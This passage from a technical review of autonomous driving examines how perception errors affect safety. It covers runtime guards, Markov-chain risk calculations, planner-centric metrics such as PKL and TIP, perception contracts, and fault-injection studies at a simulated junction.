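| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard raised the success rate on unfamiliar routes by 10.6 percentage points, a reported relative gain of 15%. It slightly worsened results on familiar routes, where the network already drove well and the guard had less to correct. On Bench2Drive, another benchmark the network handles well, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

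The guard exchanged collisions for delays, as the next table shows for the unfamiliar routes.

| Routes with | No guard | Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A low-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The share of routes that ran out of time also rose, by 5 to 8 percentage points. Because the driving score penalises both crashes and delays, it barely changed. The team argues that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That seems right for judging the guard's effect on safety, but a car that drives too slowly on nine routes out of ten would be hard to use and might endanger the traffic behind it.

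The collision rates of 6.3% and 3.0% correspond to only about 19 and 9 of 300 runs, with each route run three times. The fall in vehicle collisions, from about 14 runs to 10, could easily be chance. The results without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself. Both versions used the same network weights and test protocol, but running them on the same computers would have made the comparison more reliable.

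In one test, the network drove the car towards a painted wall that it had identified as open road. The radar channel detected a solid object, and the guard intervened. In another test, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard cannot plan a better route, so it could only stop the car.

Most of the guard's information comes from the network it supervises. If the network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule may not trigger, though the radar might still trigger the collision rule. Even the radar channel depends on the network, because the guard ignores objects outside a corridor around the network's planned path. The team states that the guard's safety guarantee holds only if perception reports the hazard correctly, and they deliberately didn't measure perception quality. The tests therefore show that the guard helped this network in these scenes, but not how often both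 would miss the same hazard.

### A guard with its own detector

Bansal and colleagues reduce this dependence with Perception Simplex, which gives the guard a separate and much simpler obstacle detector. The main driving software is Apollo, while the guard uses Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that uses only lidar points and has no neural network. It follows the points outward from the car and marks an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees.

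To avoid a collision, a car needs an accurate enough distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that it must not cross. The detector doesn't classify objects, because the car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. If the detector finds an obstacle that is on a possible collision course but missing from Apollo's object list, the guard brakes.

Because the program follows fixed geometry, the team could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar to detect it at each distance. They then derived the highest speed from which the car can always stop in time. In their simulated setup, that speed is 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h) for a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle as tall as the back of a sedan. The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a pedestrian who walks into the car's path.

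The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic check matched 7,402 to detections. The team examined the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two, and concluded that the detector had missed none. Even if the 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in 2,500. Many are successive views of the same object, so the evidence is weaker than that.

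They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, including 800 in which they removed the vehicle from Apollo's reported detections. Below 17.71 m/s, the guarded car did as well in those runs as a car that braked from the start. Above that speed, it crashed more often.

Weather limits the guarantee. If haze cuts the simulated lidar's range from 100 metres to 10, the same formula gives a safe speed of about 44 km/h. In dense fog, the range would be about 1 metre, and a lidar mounted 2.3 metres above the road wouldn't reach the ground. The calculation also covers only missed obstacles, not the parts of the program that reduce false alarms.

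The guard also stops intervening once Apollo detects the object, even if Apollo then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues note that hitting a deer, for example, may be safer than swerving into traffic, and their guard can't determine which is better. They list the Tempe crash among the failures that motivated the design, but Uber's software had detected the woman more than five seconds before impact and predicted her path wrongly. If the guard had counted her entry on the object list as a detection, it would not have braked for her.

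| | KAUST guard | Perception Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of obstacle information | The supervised network, plus radar | A separate lidar detector |
| Reason to intervene | The command breaks a rule | The main system has missed an obstacle |
| Response | Limits throttle, braking and steering | Brakes and limits speed |
| Main condition for the guarantee | Perception reports the hazard correctly | The obstacle is stationary and tall enough, the air is clear and the car is below a set speed |
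| Errors it may not catch | Hazards missing from both the network's output and the radar | Objects that the main system detects but misjudges |

Designers can also combine voting with a simpler backup. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with several different AI perception models, a voter that resolves their disagreements, a backup perception path without AI, and a switch between the AI path and the backup. If all the AI models make the same mistake, the voter has no disagreement to resolve, so the backup helps only if something else triggers the switch.

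## Calculating the risk of the whole system from perception error rates

A low miss rate, whether for one channel or several combined, isn't enough to calculate the probability that a car does something unsafe, because that also depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose two detectors each miss pedestrians in 2% of frames. One misses scattered single frames, which occasionally delays the car's response by a tenth of a second. The other misses one pedestrian in 50 for the whole approach, and the car may hit that person.

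Errors also differ in consequence and timing. Missing a pedestrian behind the car rarely matters. If the system misses a pedestrian 60 metres before a crossing, the car still has time to brake, but at 15 metres it does not. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a score that takes detection time into account. In one of its results, recall (the share of objects detected) is 0.50 and the safety score is 0.47. In another, recall is only 0.35, but the safety score is 0.58.

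### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the probability that a car meets a safety requirement by combining a table of the perception module's mistakes with the controller that acts on the module's labels.

The table is a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each label for each true object. This is the matrix from their main example.

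| Label | True pedestrian | True other object | Truly empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

In the example, a car drives along a row of road cells towards a spot on the sidewalk beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is there, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there, and it must never stop earlier. The team wrote these requirements in temporal logic. The first is roughly:

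```
□ ((pedestrian ∧ in_cell_56) → stopped)
```

At each step, the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed, and its speed can change by one. The perception module also produces a new label, which the controller treats as true. If the label is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan to stop in cell 56. If it is "other object", the controller slows the car to speed 1 and keeps it moving. If it is "empty", the controller speeds the car up to the maximum.

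This behaviour forms a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state is the car's cell and speed. To build the chain, the team fixes the true object. For each state and label, they then look up what the controller would do and add the label's probability to the matching transition.

For example, suppose a pedestrian is present and a car at speed 3 has just enough room to stop. The car slows to speed 2 if the perception system outputs "pedestrian" or "other object", which has a probability of 10/15 + 2/15, or 80%. The other 20% of the time, the system outputs "empty" and the car speeds up to 4, after which it can no longer stop in time. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement. If developers know how often each kind of scene occurs, they can weight the results to get an overall figure.

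### Speed, precision and recall

One of the team's results is simple enough to check by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is exactly the distance to cell 56. It therefore has to slow down at every step. In the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "other object" will do, but in the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 8.9%. (The paper prints 0.895 because of a misplaced decimal point.)

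The same calculation works for other speeds if the car starts at the last cell from which it can still stop.

| Speed | Suitable labels needed in a row | Chance of stopping in cell 56 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.9% |

The perception module is equally accurate in every row. In the full results, the chance of stopping for a pedestrian also generally fell as the starting speed or the maximum speed rose. A slow car gets more readings before the crossing and can recover from a wrong one. When no pedestrian was present, higher speeds usually made the car more likely to correctly keep driving, because wrong readings are less likely to bring a fast car to a stop.

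The team also varied recall and precision, which falls as false pedestrian labels become more common. Developers often favour recall for safety. With 90% recall and 95% precision, the team's formula gives about a 2% chance that the system labels an empty sidewalk "pedestrian". Raising recall to 99% while precision drops to 80% increases that chance to about 12%. As expected, settings with higher recall made the car more likely to stop, both for a pedestrian and for nothing. Maximising either measure could not satisfy all the requirements, so the best setting depends on the controller and on how bad each kind of failure is.

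### Accounting for distance and groups

A single matrix treats detections at all distances alike. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) later used a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. The paper evaluated YOLOv3, a camera-based detector trained on a different dataset, on 85 scenes from nuScenes. YOLOv3 detected only 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 metres, and the calculated probability that the car would meet its requirement was about 20% even at a maximum speed of 1. Using separate matrices roughly doubled the calculated probability at low speeds.

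An average can hide the effects of weather and light as well as distance. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measures the greatest range at which a detector's confidence stays consistently above a threshold, using recordings from clear days, rainy days and rainy nights. It shows that both the average quality of detection and its variability change with distance.

The 2023 version also changes what counts as a correct detection. It replaces the labels for individual objects with statements such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance band", because if five people are waiting at a crossing, the car needs to detect only one of them to stop. This raises the calculated probability of safe behaviour, since missing the other four no longer counts as an error.

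But the change can also hide dangerous misses. Lidar covers the full circle around the car, so detecting a pedestrian behind the car could make the statement true even if the detector misses one in front. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a Caltech thesis chapter that extends this work, divides each band into patches about as wide as a car. For bands within 10 metres that contained only pedestrians, a lidar detector called PointPillars gave the right description 72% of the time, compared with 65% for patches. The safety probabilities calculated from patches fell between the overly pessimistic ones from individual objects and the overly optimistic ones from whole bands.

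On the full nuScenes validation set, PointPillars labelled 14,884 of 23,500 pedestrians correctly, mislabelled 650 as other objects and missed 7,966. Its detection rate ranged only from 60% to 66% across distance bands, so distance made much less difference than the choice of what to count. *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, the journal version of this work, checked the calculated probabilities in simulation.

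### When errors last for several frames

All of these calculations draw a new label at every step, independently of the last one. Real errors often persist, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. But if each miss continues into the next frame with a probability of 0.9, the chance is 0.02 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.3%, which is about four million times as high for the same average miss rate.

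| Chance that a miss continues | Chance that five given frames are all misses |
| --- | --- |
| 2% (independent) | 0.00000032% |
| 50% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 1.9% |

At ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in five frames. Over a five-second approach, the chance of five or more misses in a row is about one in 7 million if misses are independent, and about 7% if each miss has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another.

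Persistence can also make a system safer than the independent calculation implies. The car that started at speed 10 had an 8.9% chance of stopping because it needed ten suitable labels in a row. If the first label lasted for the whole approach, the chance would be 67%, the probability that the label is "pedestrian". Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk when a single bad reading can cause the controller to fail, and understates it when the controller needs only an occasional good reading.

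Developers can account for errors that persist across frames by including the previous label in each state of the Markov chain. They then need labelled sequences of frames to measure how long errors last, including the rare, long ones. A tracker also changes the calculation because it can keep track of an object that the detector briefly misses, but may also preserve a wrong label.

The probabilities in the thesis chapter are far below the 99.9999% or more that developers often expect of a safety-critical system. The chapter attributes this partly to leaving tracking for future work and partly to testing a detector with only one type of sensor. With randomly generated matrices, the calculated probability came close to 1 once the detection rate for pedestrians exceeded 99%.

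### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

The Markov-chain method needs a simple model of the car and its surroundings. Another approach is to run a planner twice on a recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much its plan changes.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced a measure of this kind called planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. For each moment in the next few seconds, it gives a probability for every place the car might be. If P is the distribution with the true objects and Q the one with the detected objects, the divergence at that moment is

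D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all positions x. PKL adds this up over the planning period and is zero if perception is perfect.

Suppose there are only two possible positions, one before a crossing and one beyond it. With a pedestrian on the crossing, the planner gives these positions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence is about 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car, they might change to 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence would be only 0.002. A standard accuracy score could count the two misses equally.

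PKL penalised missed vehicles more when they were close or fast, without being programmed to. When PKL and standard measures differed on which scene had the worse errors, people chose the same scene as PKL 79% of the time. But the score depends on the quality of the planner, whose most likely position was off by 1.27 metres on average. It also assumes that other road users don't react during the planning period. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) shows that the score also changes with the detector's confidence threshold, so a comparison between detectors depends partly on where developers set that threshold.

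*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) argues that a change in the car's movement is a poor measure of the harm a perception error causes. Detecting a cone that isn't there may cause a long but harmless detour, while a small sideways shift may make the car hit a real cone. The paper's measure, TIP, uses the planner's utility function, which gives a value to each action in each possible scene. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

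In the paper's example, a car 2 metres wide approaches a cone that is safely to the left of its path. The perception module wrongly places the cone in the car's path. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, and braking hard has a utility of −5.

| Position of the cone | Keep going | Brake hard | Preference for keeping going |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Perceived | −10 | −5 | −5 |

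The error lowers the preference for the correct action by 10, and the car brakes needlessly. TIP calculates this change for every alternative action and returns the largest drop.

Li and Yang split any perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes the preference between two actions, and a planning-invariant part, which doesn't. In this example, the whole error would have been planning-invariant if the perception module had placed the cone to the right of the car's path instead of the left.

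TIP also detects errors that change the preference without changing the choice. If an error lowers the preference for continuing from 5 to 1, the car still continues. The wrong fact isn't pivotal, and PKL may be close to zero, but another small error could now change the decision. A reasoner that outputs only "go" or "stop" doesn't show how strong its preference is, so developers would have to add utilities or probabilities to use TIP.

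In one test, Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the perceived scene of a car that was travelling at 14 m/s and needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL rated the missed detection as worst when the obstacle was closest. TIP rated it as worst at 30 metres, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even after detecting it. TIP's rating is right if the only aim is to avoid collisions, but braking for the obstacle at 20 metres would have reduced the impact speed from 14 m/s to roughly 9. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar flaw, since it was designed not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash. A utility function that includes impact speed would avoid this problem.

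Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes in which TIP and another measure ranked the errors differently. The drivers agreed with TIP over PKL 61% of the time, and over the standard nuScenes score 82% of the time. The scenes came from road tests by the company that employs both researchers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The choice of measure also affects how long training seems worthwhile. The nuScenes score generally kept rising over 15 rounds, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh.

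Neither measure gives the probability of a crash. Developers can use them to rank errors or detectors, but Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

There is some evidence that a change can raise standard accuracy scores while making driving worse. A lane-detection study, whose abstract appears in a US government research archive beside *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics*, found strong negative correlations (−0.55 or below) between standard accuracy scores and a measure of how well a car would stay in its lane. According to the study, some apparent improvements may have had this effect.

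### Risk in the worst cases

An average can also hide a rare mistake with a very high cost. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the risk from misread traffic signs with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. In the paper's tests, these are the worst 10%.

Suppose a sign has a 94% chance of being a speed limit sign and a 6% chance of being a stop sign. The car can treat it as a speed limit sign, or it can slow down as it would for a construction warning. The losses below are made up for illustration.

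| The car treats the sign as | Cost if it is a speed limit | Cost if it is a stop sign | Average cost | Average of the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A speed limit | €0 | €20,000 | €1,200 | €12,000 |
| A construction warning | €1,500 | €5,000 | €1,710 | €3,600 |

In the first row, the worst 10% of cases consists of the 6% that cost €20,000 and another 4% that cost nothing, so their average cost is (0.06 × 20,000) / 0.1 = €12,000. Treating the sign as a speed limit has the lower average cost across all cases, but slowing down has the lower tail risk.

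Liu and colleagues estimate the probabilities from a short series of images and choose the label with the lowest tail risk. As the car approaches, they combine these risks over time, giving recent images more weight. The car acts on a label once the label's combined risk falls below a limit, which was €10,000 in their tests. A lower limit makes a wrong action less likely but may leave less time to carry out the right action.

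They tested the method on ten types of German traffic sign, adding blur and random noise to imitate distance and poor visibility. Choosing the label with the lowest risk led to the correct action nearly 20% more often than choosing the most probable label. With poor images, the method often chose the construction sign, because slowing down was usually the safest response.

The developers set the costs, so a different cost table can lead to a different action. The method also covers only wrong labels. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) lists other ways a sign-recognition system can fail, including producing no output, losing a sensor and activating too late.

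### Perception contracts

To calculate risk with a perception contract, developers first prove that the car is safe as long as perception errors stay within stated bounds. They then test how often the errors stay within those bounds.

A simplified lane-keeping system shows how the proof works. Suppose a car can drift up to 0.75 metres from the centre of its lane before crossing a line. At each step, the controller corrects half of the offset it perceives, while wind can push the car up to 0.1 metres sideways. If x is the true offset, e the perception error and w the push from the wind, then

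new offset = x − (x + e)/2 + w = x/2 − e/2 + w.

If the car starts within 0.75 metres of the centre and the perception error never exceeds 0.55 metres, the new offset is at most 0.375 + 0.275 + 0.1 = 0.75 metres. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves its lane. This limit on the perception error is the contract. The proof doesn't require a model of how the neural network processes images.

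Conformance means that a real perception module meets its contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated aircraft landing, and have used them to prove safety properties such as staying in the lane. But the perception software and its dependence on the environment are too complex for researchers to prove conformance, so they check conformance on recorded inputs and outputs.

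Even if a perception module meets its contract in nearly every frame, the proof can still fail to cover many drives. If a module processes ten frames per second and meets its contract in 99.9% of them, with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation in a minute is about 45%. Most violations may do no harm. In the lane example, a single 1-metre error moves a centred car at most 0.6 metres, which keeps it inside the lane. Two such errors in a row, in the same direction, could move it 0.9 metres and take it over the line. Developers therefore need to measure how large violations are and how long they last, as well as how often they occur.

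The thesis chapter shows how to derive a contract from a requirement on the whole system, using the car and pedestrian again. Its contract limits the detection rate instead of the size of each error. The team required the car to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units. By testing many possible confusion matrices, they estimated that the controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622, where r is the detection rate for pedestrians and is at least 0.6. Combining the two gives

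r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 71% at a distance of 5. Beyond about 7, the minimum of 60% applies. PointPillars, with an overall rate of 63%, would recognise too few at distances below about 6. The requirement itself is far too weak for a real car, since it allows an 11% chance of failure at a distance of 1 and sets no limit on failure at 10, but the same steps would work with a stricter one.

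*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) argues that simple error probabilities, like those in a confusion matrix, are too limited to describe real vision systems. It proposes a Markov model that gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Developers verify the model's safety, then validate the model in the environment where they plan to use the system. If the model doesn't match that environment, the safety calculation may not apply.

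### Conditions missing from the data

Each method takes its inputs from somewhere, and those inputs may be wrong in conditions that nobody has tested.

| Method | Main inputs | What can go wrong in an untested condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markov chain | Error rates from labelled frames, a model of the car and its controller | The error rates are too low |
| PKL | Labelled scenes, a planner trained on recorded driving | The planner responds badly even to the true objects |
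| TIP | Labelled scenes, a planner's utility function | The function gives the wrong value to an unfamiliar outcome |
| Tail risk | The network's probabilities, a table of costs | The network is confident in the wrong label, so the calculated tail contains no large cost |
| Perception contract | A model of the car's motion, a controller, labelled tests of perception | Errors exceed the bounds more often than in the tests |

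Suppose a car fails to stop for a pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters in clear weather and once in 100 in dense fog, and 1% of encounters are in fog. The overall failure rate is then about 11 in 100,000, and fog causes more than 90% of the failures. If the test data contain no fog, developers will calculate a rate of one in 100,000, about one-eleventh of the true rate. Collecting more clear-weather data would reduce the statistical uncertainty in that estimate but would not correct the error caused by leaving out fog.

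Even when the data include the right conditions, developers need about 3 million independent tests without a violation to show with 95% confidence that perception violates its contract less than once in a million cases.

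## How hybrid driving systems have been tested and argued to be safe

To estimate how many crashes a false fact causes, developers need to know how often perception produces it and how much it raises the chance of a crash. They can measure how often it occurs from labelled recordings, but to measure the added risk they have to observe what the car does when its reasoner receives the false fact.

| Test design | Facts the reasoner receives | Can it reveal a reasoner trusting a wrong fact? |
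| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle perception | Correct ones, from labels or a simulator | No, apart from occasional labelling errors |
| Real perception on recorded data | A detector's output | Partly, because the plan may be wrong but the recording never reacts to it |
| Closed-loop simulation | A detector's output on simulated images, or simulator facts | Yes, if a detector supplies the facts, though its errors may differ from those on real roads |
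| Deliberate corruption | Facts that the tester has deleted, added or altered | Yes, but not how often such errors occur |
| Road driving | The car's own | Yes, but rarely, and only if someone compares the logs with the real scene |

Tests on recorded data are open-loop, meaning the planner's decisions don't affect what happens next. If the planner fails to brake for a pedestrian, the recorded car still brakes as its human driver did, so the next frame shows a safe scene. In a closed-loop test, the car would keep moving towards the pedestrian.

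Running the same scenes twice, once with detected facts and once with correct ones, helps show whether perception or the rules caused a failure. The rules are probably at fault if the decision is wrong both times, while perception is at fault if the decision is wrong only with detected facts.

A low final score can come from a stage other than perception. Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems*, measured accuracy at each stage of a system that read images of sound recordings and judged whether a sequence obeyed a rule about time. The system classified 78% to 80% of the images correctly and got 83% to 87% of the relations between them right, but its final judgments were right only 52% to 71% of the time (guessing would score 50%). The team traced the drop to overfitting in a later stage, which better perception would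 have done little to fix.

### NS-Plan on recorded roads

Wei and AbdAlmageed tested NS-Plan mainly with real perception on nuScenes recordings. Its language model proposes three to six rules for each frame, based on facts from a camera-based detector. Each rule suggests one of nine actions, such as yielding or changing lane, and one of six target speeds. The solver Clingo combines these suggestions with fixed safety rules and outputs a single decision, such as "yield, speed zero".

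A trajectory decoder then turns the decision into a path. It converts the decision into numbers that adjust both the neural planner's internal state and the starting speed of a simple model of the car's motion. In that model, a car with speed v, heading ψ, acceleration a, steering angle δ and wheelbase L moves as follows, where a dot means the rate of change:

ẋ = v cos ψ, ẏ = v sin ψ, v̇ = a, ψ̇ = (v tan δ) / L

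Finally, a neural network adds a limited correction to the path:

final path = modelled path + λ tanh(correction)

Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the correction can't move any coordinate by more than λ.

In NS-Plan, a wrong fact affects both the language model and the solver. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the language model may propose driving at normal speed, and the safety rules would not reject this because the facts include no pedestrian. NS-Plan sends contradictory or badly formed rules back to the language model, but consistent, well-formed rules based on a false fact pass this check. The neural planner also receives image features directly, so it might still respond to the pedestrian.

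The table compares NS-Plan with MomAD, the end-to-end planner it builds on.

| Measure | MomAD | NS-Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from the recorded path | 0.60 m | 0.49 m |
| Average collision rate, all scenes | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Average collision rate, turning scenes | 0.32% | 0.07% |

The fall of 0.02 percentage points in the second row amounts to about one frame, since the validation set has roughly 6,000 frames (150 scenes of about 20 seconds, sampled twice a second). The stated uncertainty is ±0.01 points, and SparseDrive, an older planner without a solver, already had a rate of 0.08%. The improvement on turning scenes is larger, but those scenes are only a subset of the data, so it amounts to fewer than 15 frames.

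The team also tested the solver and the motion model separately. Adding either one alone to MomAD raised the collision rate to 0.11%, while adding both lowered it to 0.07%. In an earlier version of the paper, which lacked the solver-only test, the team concluded that logical reasoning was essential for safety. The solver-only result doesn't support crediting logic for the improvement, but there were too few collisions to show that the solver does harm.

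NS-Plan had a success rate of 21.82% in a closed-loop test. The figure doesn't show whether each failure began with a wrong fact, a bad rule or a badly executed decision.

The earlier version traces one decision. The car was travelling at 6.9 m/s when a pedestrian crossed 4.5 metres ahead. The solver received a time to collision of 0.89 seconds and chose "yield, speed zero". The decoder's plan started about 2 m/s below the car's actual speed and initially braked at about 2 m/s². At that constant rate, the planned path would be about 6 metres long, which would take the car past the pedestrian's position. To stop in time from 6.9 m/s, the real car would need to brake at about 5.3 m/s². Although the decision was right, avoiding a collision therefore depended on the car braking harder later or the pedestrian moving out of the way. MomAD, which has no solver, also slowed down.

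The main text reports no test with corrupted facts. A simple test would delete a pedestrian from the solver's facts but leave the camera images unchanged. If the planned path still had the car slow down, the neural planner would be compensating for the error. Otherwise, the car would be relying on the fact list.

### A reasoner tested only on correct facts

The system in *From Scene Graphs to Answers* answers questions but doesn't drive, and its scene descriptions came from the human-made labels in nuScenes. The symbolic solver and language model together correctly answered 80.6% of 5,916 questions from ten scenes, compared with 75.2% for the language model alone. Accuracy rose most on counting questions, from 65.5% to 75.7%.

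This is good evidence that exact operations on a list of objects help when the list is correct. However, about one answer in five was wrong even with oracle perception, so a better detector would not remove those errors.

The effect of an incomplete list has not been tested. The solver abstains if it cannot interpret a question or finds several possible answers, but doubtful facts do not make it abstain. If the list omits a pedestrian, the solver would answer that nobody is ahead, and the question would never reach the language model.

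Counting is especially sensitive to detection errors. PointPillars, the lidar detector from the earlier risk calculations, detected 63% of the pedestrians in nuScenes. If it missed each pedestrian independently and made no false detections, it would count a group of four correctly only about 16% of the time (0.63⁴).

When attributes are missing, the system also uses defaults, treating a vehicle with no recorded motion as stopped and a pedestrian with none as standing. These defaults may rarely matter with human labels, but a learned detector could often fail to determine motion. Uber's software made a similar assumption in Tempe when it treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. According to the paper, its results don't establish robustness to errors from learned perception.

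### Corrupting facts on purpose

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, inserted errors between perception and control. In their simulation, a car had to cross a one-way street where five other cars had the right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. A simple rule-based controller predicted when the junction would be free, chose the nearest gap it could reach within the speed limit, and adjusted the car's speed to match. The controller had no logic solver, but it treated the reported positions as true, as a logic solver would.

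The team ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them. The next table shows how much each kind of error multiplied the odds of a collision. The last column converts the published odds into approximate collision rates.

| Error | What the controller received | Odds of a collision | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | Positions with ordinary sensor noise | 1 | 1.3% |
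| Missed car | One car left out | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | All cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide left out | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Rotated view | Every position turned by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Invented car | A car that wasn't there | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Delay | Positions 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Wrong distance | Every distance scaled by the same random factor | 1.46 | 1.9% |

The increase in risk was statistically significant for every type of error except wrong distances. Leaving cars out did the most harm, as the crossing program would suggest, because a missing car can make an occupied gap look free. Inventing cars also raised the risk. At this junction, a false obstacle could push the car towards a different and worse gap, as well as make it wait needlessly.

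The same error could be dangerous or harmless depending on which car it affected. Omitting or inventing the first car in the queue multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.09. The same error multiplied the odds by 5.00 for the second car and reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline for the third. Turning the view 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but no turn to the left had a significant effect. The other cars all came from the left, so these results probably depend on the layout of this junction.

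Timing also had a threshold. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. At 54 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres in the shorter time and 8.7 metres in the longer. Without added errors, the smallest gap between the cars averaged 8.6 metres, so the longer delay could use up a typical margin.

### How often, and for how long

Nascimento and colleagues also varied the probability of an error from 1% to 50%.

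| Probability of an error | Odds of a collision | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.36 | 3.0% |
| 25% | 3.47 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 8.53 | 10.0% |

The first two rows are not significantly different from the baseline, but this does not necessarily mean that a reasoner can tolerate a 5% error rate, because the probability had two different meanings. In half the conditions, the simulator determined at random in each control cycle, about 70 times a second, whether to insert the error. In the other half, it did this once at the start, and the error either lasted for the whole run or never occurred. At a probability of 1%, about 99 out of 100 of these runs therefore contained no added error.

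Averaged over the five settings, errors were present 18.2% of the time both when they flickered on and off and when they were permanent. About 3% of runs ended in a collision with flickering errors and 4.8% with permanent ones, although fewer than one run in five in the permanent case contained an error. If the unaffected runs crashed at the baseline rate, about 20% of the affected ones would have crashed. A lasting error was therefore far more dangerous than the same amount of error spread over many short moments, as expected from the earlier calculation about consecutive misses.

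Nascimento and colleagues' result for the gap between the cars is harder to accept. They report that added errors reduced the smallest gap by an average of 1.6 metres. In the conditions with permanent errors, the average reduction was 1.73 metres, even though more than 80% of those runs had no error. For the errors alone to produce that average, they would have had to shrink the gap by an average of 9.5 metres in the remaining runs, but only 8.6 metres were available. Something else must have differed between the baseline runs and the others. The rise in collisions from 0.8% to 10% doesn't have this problem, because every run in that comparison used the error-injection software.

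The study covers one junction, one simple controller and no pedestrians. It gives the chance of a crash once an error occurs, but the team chose the error rates, so the results don't measure how often a real car would crash.

A learned planner may respond differently to false facts. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method for giving end-to-end planners explicit information about traffic lights and signs. The paper tests the method by removing some of the detected lights and signs, adding false ones and shifting the distances of others, then scoring the planned paths on recorded and reconstructed scenes. It reports that performance declined gradually as the errors became more severe. This is encouraging, but the score combines safety, progress and comfort, so a gradual decline could still include a few sudden failures, such as driving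 through a red light.

Developers can also insert hypothetical facts to decide where a car should look. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) adds imaginary objects to the planner's input to find the places where an object would change the decision. The system then examines those parts of the image more closely. On three driving datasets, this recovered 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that a first pass had missed and that would each have required braking on their own. It found 85% to 97% of those that the study's reference detector could detect. The method can't recover a pedestrian whom the closer look also misses.

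### End-to-end systems under poor perception

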